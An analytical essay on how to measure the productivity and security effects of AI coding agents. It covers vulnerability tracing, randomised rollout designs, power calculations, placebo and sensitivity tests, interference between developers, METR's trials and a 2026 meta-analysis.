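Several organisations keep lists of failures linked to AI. By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 vulnerabilities in which an AI tool helped write the faulty code. According to *About Vibe Security Radar*, the system starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability, traces the corrected lines back to the commit that introduced them, and looks there for an AI tool's signature. A language model then checks whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

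The lab had scanned 46,831 advisories, and only 24% of them, about 11,200, had a fix to trace. The 78 cases are therefore 0.17% of all the advisories or 0.7% of the traceable ones, but neither percentage is the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the lab's researcher Hanqing Zhao calls the count a lower bound and says the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written. His example is OpenClaw, a project with over 300 advisories that seems to be largely AI-written. Most traces of AI have been removed from it, and the team could confirm only about 20 of the project's cases.

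Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Riskier code could explain the increase, but so could more AI-written code, more people searching for flaws or more tools that sign their commits.

Comparing how often agents and people introduce vulnerabilities requires knowing how much code each produces. In a hypothetical example, agents make 3.5 million commits that lead to 35 known vulnerabilities, while people make 40 million that lead to 600. The rates are 10 per million commits for agents and 15 for people. This difference would not establish that using agents reduces vulnerabilities. Agents' code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws, and agents may have had easier tasks. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that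 vulnerabilities it attributed to AI had an average severity of 7.3 to 7.5 out of 10, similar to those introduced by people, but severity does not show how many vulnerabilities there are.

Incident lists are even more selective. *Agent Authenticator* describes five incidents, chosen because they involved coding agents or developers' credentials, had public analyses and illustrated different ways to fail. A list of failures is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but it leaves out the days when agents worked safely, the outages that people caused without them and the faults that agents caught. A comparison can also become a causal claim as others repeat it. The AI-generated summary of an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), states that AI tools "doubled" the rate of leaks, although GitGuardian had only compared two groups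 of commits.

### A design for rare failures

A company with many separate services could get much better evidence by giving them access to coding agents in a random order. Suppose it has 100 services and gives agents to another 25 every eight weeks. For 24 weeks, some services have agents and others don't yet, and the company can compare the two groups within each week. Services that share a team should start together, to limit interference. If managers insist on choosing the order, the company needs the staggered difference-in-differences methods and has to defend the assumption of parallel trends.

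The company should keep the scanner's version and rules fixed and use them to rescan old copies of the code. Surikov's results suggest keeping a second scanner that the agents never see. To measure detection, security staff can spend equal time auditing randomly chosen services from both groups and plant harmless faults in test copies. If they find 60% of the planted faults in one group and 40% in the other, a difference in recorded vulnerabilities may come from detection alone.

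People who investigate an incident should judge its cause and severity without knowing who or what wrote the code. Someone must first remove author names, agents' signatures and descriptions that identify the author. The style of the code may still reveal the author, so investigators should also guess who or what it was. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Each incident should count against the service where the faulty change began, even if a different service went down. Otherwise, a fault in shared code could be counted in the comparison group.

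The main outcome should be failures per service per week, which includes the effect of writing and releasing more code. Failures per deployment and per thousand lines of code can then help explain the result.

How many services the company needs depends on how rare the failures are. If they occur independently and the two groups have equal time at risk, the number of failures needed in the group without agents is about:

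7.84 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

R is the failure rate with agents divided by the rate without them. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 25% increase, R is 1.25 and 283 failures are needed. The table converts this number into years of service operation in each group. The rate for failed deployments, 0.31 a week, comes from Alenezi's stronger simulated team, and the other two rates are assumptions.

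| Increase to detect | Failures needed without agents | Failed deployments (0.31 a week) | Outages (one in 2 years) | Serious vulnerabilities (one in 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 283 | 18 years | 570 years | 2,800 years |
| 50% | 79 | 5 years | 160 years | 790 years |
| 100% | 24 | 1.5 years | 50 years | 240 years |

The 100 services supply 1,200 service-weeks with agents and 1,200 without, or 23 service-years of each. That is just enough data to detect a 25% rise in failed deployments, allowing for the uneven split between the groups in some weeks. Detecting even a doubling of outages would take more than twice as much data.

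Failures also come in clusters, since one bad update can break the same service three times. If the variance of the failure counts is twice what it would be for independent events, the company needs twice as much data. Partial use of agents increases the data needed even more. If agents raise the failure rate by 50% but only half of the work in the treated services uses them, the overall increase is 25%, and the number of failures needed rises from 79 to 283.

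To study vulnerabilities, the company can keep tracking the code each group wrote during those 24 weeks, even after every service has agents. To study serious outages, several companies would probably have to pool their data, using the same definitions and rules for investigating.

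## Tests of whether an estimate can be trusted

If a company introduces coding agents to its services in a random order, researchers have good reason to trust a comparison between the services that have them and those that don't yet. When developers decide for themselves whether to use agents, researchers need other evidence that the comparison is fair. They can test for effects where none should exist, calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be to change the conclusion, or occasionally compare the result with a randomised trial.

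### False dates

A placebo test that uses a false adoption date before the real one should show no effect, because nobody had the agent yet. If an effect appears, the method is picking up something else, such as a seasonal pattern that differs between adopters and controls.

Repeating the test with many false dates also checks the standard errors. Out of 1,000 random sets of dates, about 50 should give a result significant at the 5% level. If 200 do, the standard errors are too small, perhaps because they were calculated as if a developer's consecutive months were independent.

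Tests that use false adoption dates miss the burst of activity around real adoption, and a study can also pass them because its estimate is imprecise. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft, the interval for the false-date estimate was about 19 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 4.9 points if we treat it as an ordinary confidence interval. A bias would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than half of the 24.0% gain that the study reported.

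### False treatments and unaffected outcomes

People also adopt tools without AI when they start something new, so these tools make a harder test. Demirer and colleagues applied their design to GitHub Pro and Docker. The effects on commits were small after the first weeks, but the results for other outcomes are less reassuring. These are the estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with standard errors in brackets:

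| | GitHub Pro | Docker | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +179% (80.9) | +183% (31.2) | +228% (17.6) | +741% (19.2) |
| Files changed | +26% (15.5) | +68% (6.4) | +51% (4.5) | +187% (4.3) |
| Commits | +14% (10.9) | +23% (3.8) | +36% (2.9) | +109% (2.7) |
| Pull requests | −23% (15.0) | +22% (3.8) | +11% (2.7) | +65% (2.3) |
| Releases | +8% (15.2) | +12% (4.7) | +10% (4.1) | +20% (2.6) |

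The placebo effects are much smaller than those of supervised agents at every stage up to pull requests, but Docker's adopters had larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than autocomplete's did. So the paper overstates the difference when it describes the placebo effects as much smaller than those of AI tools at every stage. For releases, the gap between supervised agents and Docker is about 8 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 18 if the two estimates are independent. The evidence that agents raised commits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they raised releases, although Docker may itself make software easier to release.

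GitHub Pro is a closer match for autocomplete because the adoption dates for both come from 2022 subscription records. But GitHub Pro's estimated effect on commits is based on only 1,183 subscribers, and it is consistent with no effect or with one as large as autocomplete's. Subtracting this estimate from the one for autocomplete leaves 22%, with an interval from about zero to 44%.

Researchers can also check for bias by looking at an outcome that the agent should not affect, such as a developer's commits to an open-source project that refuses AI-written code. If those commits rise by 15% in the month she installs an agent, she may be having a busy month. But the rise isn't proof of bias, because the agent may have saved her time elsewhere. The absence of a rise doesn't rule out bias either, because she may have been busy only with a project of her own. The best outcome for this test is one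 that the suspected confounder affects but AI cannot, and such outcomes are hard to find in software development.

### Pre-trend tests with little power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a problem of a given size. Suppose adopters' output is rising by 2 percentage points a month relative to the controls', and would have kept doing so without agents. A researcher compares the gap in the last month before adoption with the gap four months earlier. The true gap has grown by 8 points, but her estimate of that growth has a standard error of 6 points, so she has only a 27% chance of finding a significant difference. She will usually conclude that the trends were parallel. Six months after adoption, the drift will have added 12 points to the estimated effect.

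The test has an 80% chance of detecting a drift only if the gap grows by about 17 points over those four months, or 4.2 points a month. A drift that fast would bias the estimate by 25 points after six months, so passing the test is very weak evidence that a reported gain of 20% is real.

Jonathan Roth recommends this kind of calculation in his 2022 paper *Pretest with Caution*. He found that drifts the usual tests would often miss could produce biases as large as the effects in some published economics papers. Reporting the smallest drift that a test could reliably detect gives readers more information than reporting only that the test was not significant.

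### Bounds on violations of parallel trends

Instead of asking whether trends were exactly parallel, researchers can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth developed this approach in their 2023 paper *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*. Let δₜ be the gap that would have opened between adopters and controls by month t without AI, starting from zero in the last month before adoption. This gap is the bias in the estimate for month t. One version of the method assumes that:

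|δₜ − δₜ₋₁| ≤ M × largest month-to-month change in the gap before adoption

With M = 1, the gap can change in any month after adoption by as much as its largest monthly change before adoption. Suppose that largest change was 0.10 on a log scale and, ignoring sampling error, the estimated effect is 0.25 in each of the first three months after adoption.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
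| Largest possible bias | 0.10 × M | 0.20 × M | 0.30 × M |
| Range of effects if M = 1 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| M at which the range reaches zero | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The first month's effect holds under violations up to 2.5 times as large as the largest earlier one, but the third month's effect holds only up to 0.83 times, because the violations accumulate. Claims about lasting benefits therefore need stronger assumptions than claims about immediate ones, even when the estimates are the same size.

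Another version suits cases where adopters and controls were already drifting apart at a steady rate. It extends the earlier trend in a straight line and lets the slope change by at most a chosen amount each month. If adopters had been gaining 0.03 a month on the controls, that trend would account for 0.09 of the third month's 0.25, leaving 0.16. Letting the slope change by up to 0.01 each month adds a possible error of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, so the effect lies between 0.10 and 0.22.

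Some of the month-to-month change before adoption is noise, so small studies tend to get wide bounds. A study with only two or three earlier months can get bounds that are too narrow, because those months may not include the kind of change that matters. For coding agents, the main difficulty is choosing M. If people install agents at the start of a project, the change in the month of adoption could be many times larger than any earlier one. Results for non-AI tools can help, since they show how large that jump can be without AI.

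### Sensitivity to an unmeasured confounder

For ordinary regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett's *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, from 2020, gives a formula for the bias from a confounder that the researcher did not measure:

size of bias = SE × √df × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

SE is the ordinary standard error of the estimate, and df is the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in AI use that the confounder explains after accounting for the measured controls. R²_Y is the corresponding share for output, after accounting for both the controls and AI use.

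Suppose the estimated effect of AI use on output is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.05 and 1,600 degrees of freedom, so that SE × √df = 2. If starting a new project explains 5% of the variation in AI use and 10% of the variation in output, the bias is 2 × √(0.10 × 0.05 / 0.95) = 0.145. If the bias is upward, the true effect is 0.055. A confounder that explains the same share of the variation in AI use and in output would reduce the estimate to zero if that share were about 9.5%, which Cinelli and Hazlett call the robustness value.

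Researchers can judge whether 9.5% is a lot by comparing it with the shares explained by a variable they measured. If a developer's output in the previous quarter explains 2% of the variation in AI use and 5% of the variation in current output, a hidden confounder that explained the same shares would create a bias of only 0.064. This comparison helps only if the researchers can argue that new projects matter no more than past output does.

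A larger sample can make a result look stronger than it is. The estimate above is four standard errors from zero with 1,600 degrees of freedom. An estimate the same number of standard errors from zero with 160,000 degrees of freedom has a robustness value of only 1%. GitHub studies often have samples of that size, so a weak confounder could explain an estimate even if its p-value is tiny.

### Interference between users and non-users

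The designs so far assume that one developer's AI use does not change another's output. Suppose agents help their users complete three more pull requests a month, but the extra code takes up reviewers' time, so each non-user completes one fewer. Difference-in-differences would estimate a gain of 3 − (−1) = 4 pull requests per user. If half the team uses agents, the average gain across the team is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. Such a spillover is plausible at the company that ordered a doubling of output, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

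Interference can also make the estimate too small. If users share prompts and instruction files that help each non-user complete one more pull request, the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2. Randomising individual developers does not solve either problem, because the control group still works alongside the treated group.

Comparing whole teams helps as long as most of the interference happens within teams. A company could randomly give agents to nobody in some teams, half the developers in others and everyone in the rest. Suppose people in the teams without agents complete 10 pull requests each, while in the half-treated teams users complete 13 and non-users 9. The non-users complete 1 fewer than people in the teams without agents, a loss that a study of the half-treated teams alone could not separate from the users' gain. If everyone in the fully treated teams completes 12, giving agents to a whole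 team adds 2 pull requests per developer, half the difference of 4 between users and non-users in the half-treated teams.

This makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same team share projects and deadlines. With teams of m people and a correlation of ρ between teammates' output, n developers provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if the correlation is 0.1, 1,000 developers in teams of 20 provide only about as much information as 345 independent developers.

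Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes, tasks and meetings. Agents increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to firms' software output or employment. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A firm-level comparison includes any losses among colleagues who don't use AI, so it comes closer to what an employer wants to know. But managers chose when to adopt, and a firm that buys agents may be hiring or reorganising at the same time. Effects between firms also remain a problem, for instance when several firms' agents send pull requests to the same open-source maintainers.

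### METR's trials

METR's first randomised trial is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from a slowdown to an apparent gain is probably not just chance, but the tools and tasks had changed, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

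METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because some people who disliked working without AI did not take part or did not submit certain tasks. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has three tasks like that and seven that take 4 hours by hand or 3.8 with AI. If she submits only the seven, AI appears to save 5% of her time. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut her total time from 88 hours to 32.6, a saving of 63%.

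Even random assignment did not keep the submitted tasks comparable, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI is too low, and the estimate understates the benefit of AI.

The 63% could overstate the value of AI. Without AI, the developer might never have started the 20-hour tasks, and finishing them may be worth much less to her than 60 hours of work. A gain calculated from the tasks people did before AI could instead understate that value. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) explains that one might expect such a figure to be a lower bound, although other errors can still make it too high.

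Asking people how much they gain from AI doesn't require taking it away from them, but their answers may be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains.

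METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the newest trial, a pilot that gave everyone the same task so that nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures only the benefit of using the better model instead of the older one.

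This result is compatible with Hua's finding of no large effect of Fable 5 on merge rates, because merge rates don't measure speed. The pilot's task also has no obvious end point, since you can always make a script faster, while most pull requests only need to be good enough to merge.

### Volunteers and random access in one study

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) makes an unusually direct comparison between social scientists who chose to use an agent and those who received one at random. Its trial gave 400 researchers two months of free access to Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. After six months, these researchers had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had already adopted agents on their own produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader gave their work higher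 scores.

A study of the volunteers alone could easily have attributed the extra research to the agents. Selection probably explains part of that extra research, but the gap between the two results doesn't measure bias alone. The trial recruited only people who had not yet adopted agents, and they may have had less to gain. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

Randomly assigned access also raised AI use by only 7 to 11 percentage points. In the treated group, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The figures were 34% and 25% for data cleaning, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering an agent than about the effect of using one.

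### Checking the autocomplete estimate against experiments

Demirer and colleagues check their observational design against Cui and colleagues' randomised experiments. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36% and describe this as consistent with the experiments' estimate of about 26%. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on the experiments, so they knew the experimental estimate.

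But the 26% rise in the experiments is for pull requests, for which the observational estimate is 11%. For commits, the experiments found a rise of 13.6%, which was not statistically significant. The observational estimate is therefore higher than the experimental one for commits and lower for pull requests.

Neither gap is clear evidence of bias, because the experiments were imprecise. The gap for pull requests is 15 points, with an interval from about −6 to 36. The developers studied also differed. In the observational data, autocomplete raised commits by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% to 26% in the other three quarters. If the companies in the experiments employed few developers like the least active quarter, the average for the other three, about 23%, would be a fairer comparison.

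The check makes a very large error in the autocomplete estimate less likely. It offers little support for the 109% estimate for supervised agents, because the design could handle the timing of autocomplete subscriptions well but the timing of agent adoption badly.

### What the meta-analysis can compare

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of productivity effects from 14 studies. To compare task times with commits, it converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

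The average effect size (g) was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues conclude that benefits shrink in realistic settings. They may be right, but part of the drop could arise because g measures effects in standard deviations. In a laboratory, a task might take 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 30, so saving 20% of the time gives a g of about 0.67. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers who adopted supervised agents had averaged 5.8 commits a week before adoption, with a standard deviation of 21. A 20% increase gives a g of about 0.05, and even a doubling gives less than 0.3. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion makes some observational effects look smaller.

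Estimates from randomised and non-randomised studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). This is weak evidence that observational methods work, because the two groups of studies also differed in setting and in what they measured. All seven laboratory studies were randomised and measured task time. Three of the four non-randomised studies examined open-source projects and counted commits. The only randomised open-source study was METR's first trial, so the data can't separate the effect of randomisation from the effect of the setting.

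Ratings of study quality have the same problem. The ten estimates with a higher risk of bias averaged 0.50, and the six with a lower risk averaged 0.08. All the laboratory studies were in the higher-risk group, so this is partly a comparison of laboratories with real workplaces.

Effects also vary widely around the average. The true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3, based on the reported spread. Maier and colleagues found that the average stayed stable as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. But several studies published in 2024 and 2025 tested versions of Copilot based on GPT-3, so a study's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its model was. The search for studies ended in December 2025, and few of the studies examined agents.

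### Separating bias from real differences

Two unbiased studies can disagree because they cover different people, tools, periods or outcomes. A disagreement that remains when all of these are the same is the clearest sign of bias. At the company with the doubling target, for example, estimates of the gain from four models of the same developers ranged from 14% to 42%, largely because the highest estimate included much of the company-wide rise in output.

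Larger gaps between estimates often arise because the outcomes measured are different. The estimates that supervised agents increased the number of lines changed by 741% and the number of releases by 20% could both be correct. The estimate for releases is more relevant to a company that wants more finished products.

It is much harder to separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who choose it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers' own commits rose by 199% after they adopted Claude Code, 94% after Codex and 43% after Copilot's agent in the editor. Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code and by about 1% or less for the other two. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or it may have attracted developers who were already about to release something. A fair comparison would require assigning the tools at random to similar people.

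Even when a study follows the same developers over time, they can move their work between public and private projects. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, developers whom the study identified as users of autonomous agents did 73% of their agent activity in public projects. If adopting an agent leads developers to move work from private to public projects, their public commits rise even when their total output does not. The increase in public commits would then correctly measure the change in public activity but overstate the change in total output.

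An estimate also depends on when the study was done, because the alternatives to a new tool keep improving. If a trial in late 2026 found only a small gain from a new agent over one from the previous year, that would not mean that agents had become less useful.

Researchers can check an observational estimate for bias by running an experiment within the same study. They randomly offer an agent to some developers and estimate its effect from the random assignment, then estimate it again from when developers chose to adopt it, for the same outcome and weeks. To isolate the bias, they also need to adjust for differences between developers who respond to the offer and those who adopt on their own. Cui and colleagues' data allowed this kind of comparison for autocomplete, but the experimental estimates were too imprecise to show how biased the observational ones were. A larger study of this kind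 for coding agents would be more useful than another comparison between unrelated studies.
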